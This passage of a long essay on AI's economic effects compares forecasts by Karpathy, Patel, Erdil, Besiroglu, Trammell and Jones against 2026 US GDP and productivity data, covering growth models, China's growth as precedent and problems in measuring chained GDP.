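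Karpathy's high standards for AI make this harder to see. The programmer Willison (2025) noticed that Karpathy uses "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern that a company would hire. In October 2025, Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to build agents that worked that well.

### The American economy in late 2026

A year after the interview, US growth is above average but not unusual. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's latest release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), puts GDP growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from a first estimate of 3.4%. An annual rate assumes the same pace for a full year, so GDP grew about 1.1% in the quarter itself. The bureau's separate measure of the economy, which adds up incomes instead of spending, grew at an annual rate of 4.4%.

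One quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, reports an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) gives an average of 3.1% since 1947. Karpathy's 2% is closer to the long-run growth of American income per head, which excludes population growth, so a year of 3% growth for the whole economy would not be unusual.

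Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better place to look for AI's effects than total output. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), though officials calculated that figure before they revised GDP upwards. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3%. Over the full year to the third quarter, nonfarm business productivity rose 2.1%, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is close to the average since the Second World War.

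Spending on AI is much easier to find in the national accounts. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and business investment as a whole at 12.7%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate, its sixth fall in seven quarters.

Much of the AI equipment is imported, though. If an American company buys a server from Taiwan for $1 million, statisticians add $1 million to investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips, and finds that their contributions nearly cancelled out in the third quarter.

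Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's large model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data centre boom. He found that building data centres has raised GDP by about 0.3% in total, not per year. The figure is about 0.6% if it includes the accompanying rise in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more. One reason the effects are so small is that the economy was already near full employment, so extra demand pushes up interest rates, which holds back other investment, such as housing. Furman warns that the gains could reverse if share prices fell.

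Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees a larger effect. He thinks AI investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Furman's approach better measures what AI has changed, because it accounts for imports and for the investment that higher interest rates push out. But even Slok's figure measures what companies spend on AI, not what they gain from using it. A boom in hotel building would also raise GDP while it lasted, but it wouldn't show whether hotels change the growth rate.

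There is much less evidence of benefits from using AI. Furman believes AI has started to raise productivity slightly, but he says the signs are small and debatable and leaves them out of his estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also find only small effects on productivity so far. They think the recent pickup probably comes from causes older than generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

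Karpathy's observation about AI up to 2025 has therefore held for another year, except that AI is now visible in GDP's investment figures. We can't yet identify its effect on productivity with any confidence.

### Faster AI, ordinary growth

AI's abilities, meanwhile, have grown unusually fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. This time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's report of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, finds horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of newer, harder tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, while output per hour of work in the United States rises about 2% a year.

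The two rates measure different things, so they are compatible. METR's tasks are mostly in software, and a model that can do tasks ten times as long does not make a company ten times as productive. A 50% success rate is also far below what many employers need. Karpathy described this problem to Patel as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much effort again. He thought his team had gained two or three nines during his five years working on self-driving at Tesla. Waymo had given him a perfect demonstration drive around 2014, and more than ten years later he said that self-driving was still far from finished.

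Few companies have reorganised their work around AI. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. This fits Karpathy's account of slow diffusion, but it would also fit the early part of a large acceleration, since steam engines had little effect on British growth for decades after Watt's patent.

The statistics also lag behind the technology. On METR's trend, the best models would have passed an eight-hour working day only around May 2026, so most of the data economists have studied come from a time when AI could not do a day's work unaided. In the interview, Karpathy compared coding agents to schoolchildren and expected many years of slow improvement. The speed of this progress weakens that part of his case. His argument about diffusion doesn't depend on it, because companies can be slow to adopt even a very capable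 system, but Patel's AI workers would need less help to find a place in the economy.

Neither man's forecast has failed yet. Patel was talking about what would follow "true AGI", not about the growth rate in 2026, and Karpathy thought that AGI was about ten years away. What the figures can show is how soon we would know if growth did change:

| Annual growth | Rise in one quarter | Rise in five years |
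|---|---|---|
| 2% (Karpathy) | 0.5% | 10% |
| 3.5% (economists' median under rapid AI progress) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 4.3% (third quarter of 2026) | 1.1% | 23% |
| 20% (Patel) | 4.7% | 149% |

Growth of 20% has clearly not begun in the United States, since it would be more than four times the third-quarter rate. Revisions or a bad winter could not hide a change of that size for long. It will take much longer to tell whether growth is following the surveyed economists' main forecast of 2.5% or their rapid-progress forecast of 3.5%. The two paths differ by only about 1% of GDP after one year and 5% after five. The revision to the third quarter alone changed the estimated growth rate by 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the difference between the two forecasts.

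## Erdil and Besiroglu's economy growing 30% a year, with China as the precedent

Six months before he interviewed Karpathy, Patel heard a much more detailed case for fast growth from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Both men came from the research group Epoch AI and were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Mechanize predicts "explosive economic growth", according to Fortune, so the two had a commercial interest in the forecast. Patel had also invested in the company. Most of their argument, though, comes from their 2023 review paper, which predates Mechanize.

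### Workers that money can buy

Investors today can add machines much faster than they can add workers. If a workshop doubles its lathes but keeps the same staff, many of the lathes stand idle. Across a whole economy, too, each new machine adds less output as machines accumulate, so investment alone can't keep growth high for long. An AI system that can do everything a worker does would remove this limit, because companies could buy more of it just as they buy lathes. Extra output would pay for more machines and more AI workers to run them.

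Erdil told Patel that 1% more capital raises output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour. On these figures, with a fixed workforce, capital would have to grow about 140% a year for output to grow 30%. If an AI workforce grew at the same rate as capital, both would need to grow only about 34% a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu also account for research. Suppose an economy doubles everything physical, including its AI workers. It can then run two copies of every factory, so output should double. But some of the AI workers do research, and a new idea can be used in both copies. Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Output would then rise 2.5-fold, leaving even more to invest in the next round, so growth accelerates. Growth would accelerate even if the physical doubling alone didn't double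 output, as long as it raised output by more than 60%.

Samuel Hammond, who reviewed the argument in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from Bloom's work. Bloom and his colleagues found that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep income per head growing steadily. Hammond expects the return on extra research to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, barring a major breakthrough. He compares them to migrant workers in Qatar, who are so plentiful that one more adds very little.

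The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, reads the same study as showing that the return on research is low, not that it is falling. Erdil and Besiroglu already assume a low return, so if he is right, the study does not count against them. But the study covers a research workforce that grew by a few per cent a year, and nobody has data on one that doubles annually. Hammond could be right about that case, and growth would then not accelerate. It could still be fast, because Erdil and Besiroglu have a second argument that assumes no technological progress.

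### The payback sum

Besiroglu gave Patel a simple version of this second argument. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, costs about $30,000. By some estimates it does roughly as much computation as a human brain, about 10^15 operations a second. With software as efficient as the brain, it could do the work of an American earning $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It would pay for itself in four to seven months, and its owner could then buy another. Besiroglu concluded that the economy would double in about a year.

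| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| One chip matches one brain | At 10^16 operations a second, a high estimate for the brain, each worker needs ten chips and payback takes three to six years |
| The software is as efficient as the brain | Less efficient software needs more chips per worker |
| The chip is the only cost | Electricity adds about $30,000 over three years, and an industrial welding robot costs about $100,000 |
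| The chip's price stays at $30,000 | A rush of buyers raises the price until chipmakers build more factories |
| AI workers keep earning human wages | Doubling the workforce without adding machines and buildings cuts pay by about a quarter |
| Owners spend the earnings on more chips | Any money they spend on themselves slows the growth |

The calculation also covers only chips, while an economy consists mostly of other things. The paper puts the American capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which is about $420,000 of buildings and equipment for each worker. Without any buildings or equipment, a million new AI workers would be far less productive than a million Americans.

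The growth model in the paper deals with this by making the economy pay for both AI workers and other capital. Each year, people save a share *s* of output and invest it in whichever mix of the two raises output most. If one AI worker costs *c* dollars, the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive for 30% growth can be rearranged to give the growth rate:

*g* ≈ 0.3 × *s* × (150,000 / *c*)^0.7

They estimate *c* at $15,000. The table gives the results before any capital wears out, and adds a case in which every worker also needs a $100,000 robot.

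| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% | 60% |
| $115,000 (with a robot) | 7% | 14% |
| $150,000 (high estimate for the brain) | 6% | 12% |

At $15,000, a saving rate of 20% is enough, which is normal for a Western country. But the result depends heavily on capital lasting a long time. In the paper's cost estimate, each chip lasts three years, so about a third would need replacing every year. If all capital wore out at 30% a year, replacing it would use up the entire gain in the first cell of the table. According to a footnote in the paper, people would then have to save 40%, as some East Asian countries have done.

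Falling prices, however, would speed growth up. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the price of computation has been halving about every two and a half years, so an AI worker could cost a tenth as much after eight or nine years. Robots may not become cheap as quickly. The model therefore gives good reason to think that growth would rise well above 2% once AI could replace workers, but whether it would reach 30% depends on costs that nobody knows yet.

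Karpathy's argument about slow diffusion is weaker against this kind of growth than against growth from ordinary inventions. Cunningham imagines that AI doubles the economy's potential output every year, while actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap between them annually. At that rate, it would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap, yet actual output would grow 3.5% in the first year, 21% in the third and 56% in the fifth. However, companies have to pay for chips and power stations out of actual output, so potential output could hardly keep doubling, as the example assumes, while actual output lagged so far behind.

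### A robot city in the desert

Patel doubted that such growth would spread evenly. He found it hard to believe that McDonald's and Home Depot would grow 30% a year. He instead pictured a copy of Shenzhen, China's electronics manufacturing centre, in a desert, with robot factories building more robot factories. He thought that city might grow 10,000% a year while everything else stayed the same.

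Erdil agreed that a self-expanding robot economy could in principle be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city. But he said the smallest workable version would not be the most efficient. Chipmakers buy materials from all over the world, and a desert city would have to reproduce those suppliers before it could make its own chips. AI developers also learn from their customers. OpenAI sometimes asks ChatGPT users which of two answers is better, and it can collect such judgements only because so many people use ChatGPT. Erdil expects future AI systems to learn physical and office work in a similar way, which gives developers a reason to put them into ordinary businesses.

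Businesses may find AI workers easier to adopt than other technologies. Erdil pointed out that companies already know how to take on new staff, who may become productive in six months even in a difficult job. An AI system that could replace a worker would fit into the same routine. Companies have to reorganise their work around today's systems because these can't yet replace workers, and he gives this as one reason for their small effect so far.

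People living near the desert city might go on with their lives and read about it in the news if Patel is right, but their own employers, shops and hospitals would change if Erdil and Besiroglu are right. The two scenarios would look different in world growth statistics only briefly, because a desert city that began with one ten-thousandth of world output and really grew 10,000% a year would match today's entire world economy after two years.

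Erdil told Patel that the fastest growth might begin in a small part of the world, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. He expected regulation to be the main obstacle, so growth would be fairly even within each legal jurisdiction, such as a country or state, and very uneven between them. If two neighbouring countries start with equal output, and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 2%, the first will produce about 11 times as much as the second after ten years.

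That gap would put the slower government under enormous pressure, and this is the main reason Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would prevent explosive growth worldwide. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have limited but not stopped. They also cite Britain, which tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers got machines and blueprints out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

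The British example shows that a country struggles to stop others from adopting a useful technology, but it is weaker evidence on whether governments could agree not to adopt one themselves. Erdil admitted to Patel that the world is surprisingly capable of such restraint, as it has shown with human cloning. He called regulation the strongest objection, and thought it reasonable to give a 10% to 20% chance that global coordination would slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth. Hammond thinks the institutional obstacle is larger. In his view, existing institutions can't support so much economic activity, and growth on this scale would require massive violations of property rights.

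### China from 1980 to 2010

When Patel asked whether China's growth was of the same kind, Erdil replied that China was "not such a bad case" for getting a concrete sense of 30% growth, particularly in the late 1990s and the 2000s. He said that even then China grew more slowly than he and Besiroglu were forecasting.

China's economy grew 9.5% a year from 1978 to 2018, according to *China's Economic Transformation and Poverty Reduction over the Years* (Lugo, Raiser and Yemtsov, 2022). The World Economic Forum's *8 things you need to know about China's economy* (2016) gives an average close to 10% up to 2014. At 10% a year, an economy grows 17-fold in 30 years. At 30%, that would take 11 years.

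China's physical changes were about as large as its economic ones. According to official Chinese statistics, electricity generation rose about 14-fold between 1980 and 2010, from some 300 to 4,200 terawatt-hours a year. Cement production rose more than 20-fold, from about 80 million to nearly 1.9 billion tonnes. The share of the population living in towns and cities rose from about a fifth to about half over the same period. If electricity generation kept the same relationship to economic growth, it would have to rise 27% a year in an economy growing 30% a year. China is therefore a poor precedent for growth that leaves the landscape unchanged, although much of what it built was basic infrastructure that rich countries already have.

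Living standards in China rose enormously. Lugo and her colleagues report that rural poverty fell from 97.5% of people in 1978 to less than 1% in 2018. *China's Economic Growth in Retrospect* (2020) puts only 30% of the population, or 250 million people, in poverty in 1978, because it uses the old official poverty line of about $20 a year. By the World Bank's count, almost 800 million people have left extreme poverty.

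Yet when Easterlin, Morgan and colleagues studied surveys of life satisfaction in China, they found that it fell and then partly recovered, as it did in European countries that left communism. IndustryWeek's *Economic Growth Sows Unhappiness in China* reports that the share of people who were highly satisfied fell from 65% in 1990 to 42% in 2010 in the poorest income group, and rose from 68% to 71% in the richest. Output grew about sixfold between those years, at the average growth rate that Lugo and her colleagues give.

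Easterlin and colleagues connect the decline to rising unemployment, growing inequality and the loss of the social safety net. State employers had given many workers secure jobs and benefits, which became much rarer during the reforms. AI could cause a comparable shock. Besiroglu told Patel that wages could stay high for a while and that the many Americans who own homes or have retirement savings would benefit. But the Chinese surveys suggest that a worker who loses a secure job may still feel worse off in a very fast-growing economy.

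Some differences between China and the AI case suggest that growth with AI would be faster, and others suggest it would be slower. China's workforce grew much more slowly than its economy. The population rose from 963 million in 1978 to about 1.34 billion in 2010, or about 1% a year. China had to rely on new capital, better education, new technology and the movement of workers from farms to factories. Besiroglu argues that growth would have been much faster if the workforce had been able to multiply too.

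On the other hand, China started out poor, with an income per head in 1978 that the World Economic Forum puts at about the same level as Zambia's. Chinese companies could buy or imitate most of the power stations, steelworks and cars the country needed, because these already existed abroad. They could also sell to richer countries, while the world as a whole has no foreign customers. Economist Matt Clancy, who debated Besiroglu in 2023, accepts that such episodes of fast growth make double-digit growth easier to believe. But in *The Great Inflection?*, he and Besiroglu disagree about how far these episodes support the AI forecast, because nobody thinks that a sudden supply of intelligence caused them.

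Erdil and Besiroglu note that China has grown by about 15% in single years, so 30% would be only twice a rate that has already occurred. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because 30% is three times the rate that China sustained. Hammond objects that China started from a much lower base. He writes that a passenger can survive accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. His analogy is too strong, because no known law makes growth harder in proportion to an economy's size. But China's growth does not show that an economy can grow quickly once it has no more foreign technology to copy.

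### Who would consume the output

Patel asked who would consume the output if the economy became 100 times larger in a decade or so. Erdil thought people would want much more of what they already buy, though perhaps not 100 times more. Besiroglu, like Davidson, pointed out that the rich already consume much more than the average person. Erdil and Besiroglu both expected most of the growth to come from new kinds of goods, as it did after the Industrial Revolution.

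Chinese household consumption rose from $49 billion in 1980 to $4.4 trillion in 2016, according to The Express Tribune, a 90-fold increase before adjusting for prices. But these households were buying homes, refrigerators and cars that richer people elsewhere already owned. A rich country growing 30% a year would need new products that people wanted just as much, and those products would have to arrive far more often.

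Hammond doubts that consumption could keep up with such growth. He argues that people have only 24 hours in a day, so someone like the comedian Jay Leno can own far more cars than he has time to drive. Investors couldn't solve the problem by spending all their income on more factories, he says, because production would outrun consumption, profits would collapse, and the economy would be left with the equivalent of China's empty "ghost cities". The paper has 20% of output being saved rather than all of it, which leaves 80% for other uses, so in a steadily growing economy consumption also has to rise 30% a year.

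Erdil complained to Patel that economists often answer a claim about growth rates with an objection about levels, for example by asking how much better a haircut or a restaurant meal can get. A limit on levels would eventually stop slow growth too. Output multiplies about 2,620 times in 30 years at 30% annual growth, or in 266 years at 3%. Anyone who thinks people could never use that much should also expect ordinary growth to end within a few centuries.

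Hammond accepts this and expects AI to speed up growth for a time, after which living standards will level off at some "absurdly high" point. His argument is therefore more about how long explosive growth could last than whether it could start. At 30% a year, the economy might reach the limit within the working life of someone who saw the growth begin.

### The remaining human tasks and 10% growth by 2035

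Full automation will probably not arrive all at once, and while people still do some of the work, their tasks can slow the rest. Patel raised the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and hold down overall growth. Besiroglu agreed that the effect was real but complained that critics rarely say how large it would be. It could occur in an economy that doubles every two years or in one that doubles every five.

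The paper offers a way to quantify bottlenecks. Suppose people still do a fraction *f* of tasks and AI does the rest at almost no cost. Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which by itself multiplies output by 1/*f*. Producers can also use more of the cheap automated work to make up for scarce human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this, and is zero if they can't. Output then rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)).

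| Share of tasks that people still do | No substitution (σ = 0) | Weak substitution (σ = 1/3) | Moderate substitution (σ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, so they consider the last column realistic. If AI took over 90% of tasks within 17 years, a hundredfold rise would mean growth of more than 30% a year. If it took 40 years, growth would average about 12%. The formula also assumes unlimited AI labour. They estimate that all the world's computers at the time of writing could have run at most 100 million simulated workers, too few to multiply the world's labour supply.

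Clancy objects that automation has gone on for a century without raising growth. Machines now unload ships, assemble cars and do calculations that rooms full of people once did. The workers moved to other jobs, and American growth stayed close to 2%. In his example, machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, which frees people for the rest, but the remaining research becomes 1% harder, so growth stays the same. Besiroglu answers that earlier machines replaced small pieces of work one at a time, while a general AI could take over many at once. In 2023 he gave a 65% chance of explosive growth if AI automated the vast majority of tasks, and Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Both agreed that explosive growth would most likely require automation to speed up or become complete.

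Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI worked through a case of partial automation on its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*, in September 2025. They extended current trends to 2040 and described the single scenario they found most likely. In it, AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and annual economic growth rises from about 2% to 4%. By about 2035, AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people, and growth reaches 10%.

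Sevilla thought 30% growth would have to wait for robots. Edelman was less sure, partly because AI researchers might make robots much cheaper. Epoch AI has estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely. If AI took over all of these tasks, people would still do 70% of the work. With moderate substitution, the formula in the paper makes the economy twice as large. Doubling over ten years, on top of ordinary growth of 2%, means growth of a little under 10% a year, so the two forecasts are consistent.

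In this forecast, the 2035 economy would grow about as fast as China's did, so China is a closer precedent for it than for an economy growing 30% a year. Sevilla and Edelman compared this growth to fitting the technological change since 1995 into ten years. One of them thought it would feel "truly wild", and the other did not. Both thought people might get used to it, but they also expected high unemployment and a strong political reaction, perhaps before 2030.

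After 2035, Sevilla and Edelman's forecast depends partly on how quickly factories can make robots, which Denain and Rivière (2026) examine in detail in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* Sevilla and Edelman guessed that it might take three years to go from 10,000 capable robots to 100 million. They said that by 2040 their forecasting methods would no longer work. Sevilla also warned that his median forecast was perhaps ten years later than his most likely scenario, because he could think of more ways for things to go slowly than quickly.

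### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

Erdil and Besiroglu expected explosive growth, but not soon. In April 2025, Erdil expected AI that could do any remote job to arrive around 2045, and Besiroglu about five years earlier. They thought AI had been gaining about one major ability every three years, such as playing complex games or using language, and that it still lacked several. Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but pointed out that nobody's job is only to book flights.

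A month earlier, in a conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett, Erdil said that AI had improved faster at mathematics than he had predicted and that AI companies' revenue had grown faster too. He thought it would take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected it to take 10 to 15. Even Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap, human-level AI would produce 30% growth.

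In some fields, progress since then has been faster than any of them expected. Patel cited a trend in which the length of software tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems can often complete very large software engineering jobs when a computer can easily check the result. Its author raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

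Sevilla and Edelman made bolder forecasts about mathematics, but progress outpaced those too. One of them said it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. The other thought AI would probably solve some famous problem by 2030, but "maybe not that specific one". A proof of the hypothesis, made with AI, followed 14 months later, in November 2026.

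FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks prominent AI forecasters, including Erdil and Besiroglu, and found that everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Erdil's 2045 forecast for the automation of remote work now looks late, although remote work includes much more than software and mathematics. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that AI models still struggle with complicated real-world tasks. Researchers have tested this by having AI models manage a real café and a shop, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

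Erdil expected this kind of gap. He told Barnett that people overlook the abilities that matter most to the economy, such as adapting a plan when something goes wrong, because almost everyone has them. Mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce, and he predicted that automating their work alone would do little for growth. So far he has been right. AI has solved famous mathematical problems while the economy has kept growing at an ordinary rate.

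## Why measured GDP could stay calm while the economy is transformed

AI's effects could also be missing from GDP because of how statisticians calculate it. Karpathy couldn't find computers in the GDP curve, and Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, thinks something similar could happen with far more powerful machines. He told Epoch AI's podcast that full automation could bring explosive growth "in every intuitive sense of the term" while real GDP growth fell. He does not think this is the most likely outcome, but the way statisticians add up different goods does not rule it out.

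### How statisticians chain real GDP

To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of total spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, writes the rule as

*g* = Σ *s*ᵢ*g*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the share of spending that goes to good *i* and *g*ᵢ is the growth in its quantity.

Spending shares change, so statisticians keep updating them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates each year's growth once with the previous year's prices and once with the current year's, then takes the geometric mean of the two results. It compares years that are far apart by multiplying these yearly results together, which economists call chaining.

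Suppose a country buys only computing and childcare. It starts with 50 units of each, at $1 a unit. Over ten years, automated factories raise computing output 100-fold, or 58% a year, while childcare output stays the same. People soon have more computing than they can easily use, so its price falls by 60% a year and ends at a hundredth of a cent a unit. Childcare still costs $1.

| Method | Start | After ten years | Total growth | Average per year |
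|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $100 | $5,050 | 50.5 times | 48% |
| New prices | $50.01 | $50.50 | 1.01 times | 0.1% |
| Chained year by year | 100 (index) | 203 (index) | 2.03 times | 7.3% |

The quantities are the same in every row. At old prices, the economy has grown 50-fold, and at new prices it has hardly grown at all. The chained index has doubled, but most of that growth came early:

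| Year | Computing's share of spending at the start of the year | Growth in computing | Growth in chained GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58% | 23% |
| 5 | 14% | 58% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 58% | 0.6% |

In the tenth year alone, the country adds about 37 times as much computing as it produced in total at the start, but anyone who followed only GDP would think the economy had stagnated.

The chained figure is still a fair summary of this example. If everyone has the tastes that these prices imply, people would be about equally happy with twice as much of both computing and childcare. Using old prices would be much more misleading. Trammell imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Valued at last year's prices, this would be the greatest boom in history, but the only gain would be free orange juice for people near a beach.

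### Trammell's case for slow growth after full automation

Chained GDP reliably tracks prosperity only if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and people divide their spending between goods in the same way however rich they are. But the share of spending that goes on food falls from nearly all for a starving person to almost none for a billionaire.

Trammell illustrates the problem with an economy that at first produces only food. Food output grows 5% a year, so GDP does too. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows 1% a year. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well. But as they get used to plenty of food, they spend a larger share of their money on music. Once quartets take 80% of spending, GDP grows by 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. Growth eventually approaches 1%, although everyone is better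 off than if nobody had invented the quartet.

If the quartets then disappeared, GDP would fall further. The country would have as much food as one that never had quartets, but its real GDP would be lower. Chained GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what an economy produces. Trammell asked Epoch AI's listeners to imagine a second United States, identical to the real one in both 1950 and 2025, in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. Even with perfect measurement, its GDP growth from 1950 to 2025 could differ from that of the real United States.

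He suspects that most goods go through a similar life cycle. A new product is expensive and few people buy it, so its share of GDP is small. As it gets cheaper, sales rise faster than the price falls, so its share grows. Eventually people have nearly as much as they want, and the share shrinks again. GDP growth therefore depends mostly on goods in the middle of this cycle. Copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are now free and unlimited, for example, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

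Trammell takes this to an extreme in a model with an endless series of goods, each of which becomes free on a fixed date. Shortly before that date, its output rises towards infinity. If a good is *i* years from becoming free, its share of spending is −4*i* ln *i* and its output grows at a rate of −1/(*i* ln *i*). Multiplying the two gives 4, whatever *i* is. GDP growth is therefore constant, even though the output of every good eventually grows without limit. The rate is 400% a year in this version, but stretching the same events over 200 times as long would make it 2%.

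All of this requires the output of new goods to grow more slowly than that of old ones. Trammell gives some reasons why it might, even in a world where robots can make anything. Researchers have to divide their time among more products. If all of them working on one good could raise its productivity by 5% a year, spreading them evenly over ten goods would raise each good's productivity by only 0.5%. Manufacturers also learn by producing, and they have had little practice with a new product. Some advanced products may need many steps in sequence, which extra robots couldn't speed up. But Trammell acknowledges that semiconductors are fairly new and their output has grown very fast.

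GDP includes new machines as well as what households consume, so a boom in investment would make it harder for measured growth to stay low. If factories doubled their output of robots every year, and robots stayed at 20% of spending, robots alone would add about 15 percentage points to annual growth. For them to add only two points, their share of spending would have to fall to about 3%.

Trammell himself expects growth to rise. If people automate everything, his central guess is that growth will peak at around a million times today's rate or more. He bases this on octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and sees no reason machines couldn't eventually copy themselves as fast. But he is very unsure, and gives a one in four chance that growth in a fully automated world would peak at less than ten times today's rate. He also gives a one in three chance that something in fixed supply,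 such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently hold growth below that level. Together these give even odds that growth never rises more than tenfold. He told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" for growth to stay this low indefinitely, but that it didn't seem crazy for measured growth to be modest for a while in a world that looked very different.

Better data could fix ordinary undercounting, but not the string quartet problem. GDP includes restaurant meals but not home cooking, and it includes little of the value of free software. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States while contractors manufacture them abroad, and US statistics miss most of the resulting income. *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, estimates that this omission has lowered official US growth figures by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could widen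 to 2 points by 2028.

### The Baumol effect and weak links

Childcare plays the same role in the two-good example as live music did for William Baumol, the economist behind the Baumol effect. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes today as it did in Beethoven's time. As workers elsewhere become more productive and earn more, orchestras have to raise pay to keep their players. Live music becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people still want it, it takes a larger share of spending.

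Slow tasks can also hold back all other production. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, calls these tasks weak links. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal failed, although nearly all its other parts worked. Similarly, a factory with a thousand new robots makes nothing extra until someone connects the electricity.

Jones uses weak links to explain why computers have not transformed growth. He points out in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that the computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he says that computers can do an enormous calculation instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. He estimates that software makes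 up about 2% of the American economy, and that even an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

That estimate assumes tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If that is right, the largest gains come only after machines take over nearly all the weak links, as in Karpathy's call centre.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a model of this process and calibrated it to past American data. In it, a company can use either machines or people for each task, and switches to machines once they have improved enough compared with people. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Jones and Tonetti's paper suggests that AI will have raised output by only 4% by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about the same paper, reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the scenario with the fastest progress.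 The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then because he thinks people will automate the remaining tasks sooner.

So slow GDP growth could mean that factories are producing huge quantities of goods that people no longer spend much on, or that weak links are preventing them from producing those quantities. Counting physical output would help to tell these apart. If the output of robots, houses and electricity doubled every year while GDP grew 3%, changes in what people spend money on would explain the slow GDP growth. If GDP still grew 3% but physical output was also rising slowly, despite brilliant AI, weak links would be the better explanation.

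Another test is to imagine that a government bans the slow-growing good. If it banned string quartets, people would lose their music, but food output would continue as before and measured growth would rise. If it banned electricians, the factories would stop. Trammell similarly argues that banning beach rentals would remove their drag on GDP growth but make people worse off.

The two explanations also apply at different times. Weak links matter most while people still do some essential work. Once machines can do all the essential work, the remaining weak links would be things like land, minerals and government approval. But the effect of new goods could continue indefinitely.

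### Kokotajlo's argument that power may change first

Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack the financial system long before AI could run the whole economy.

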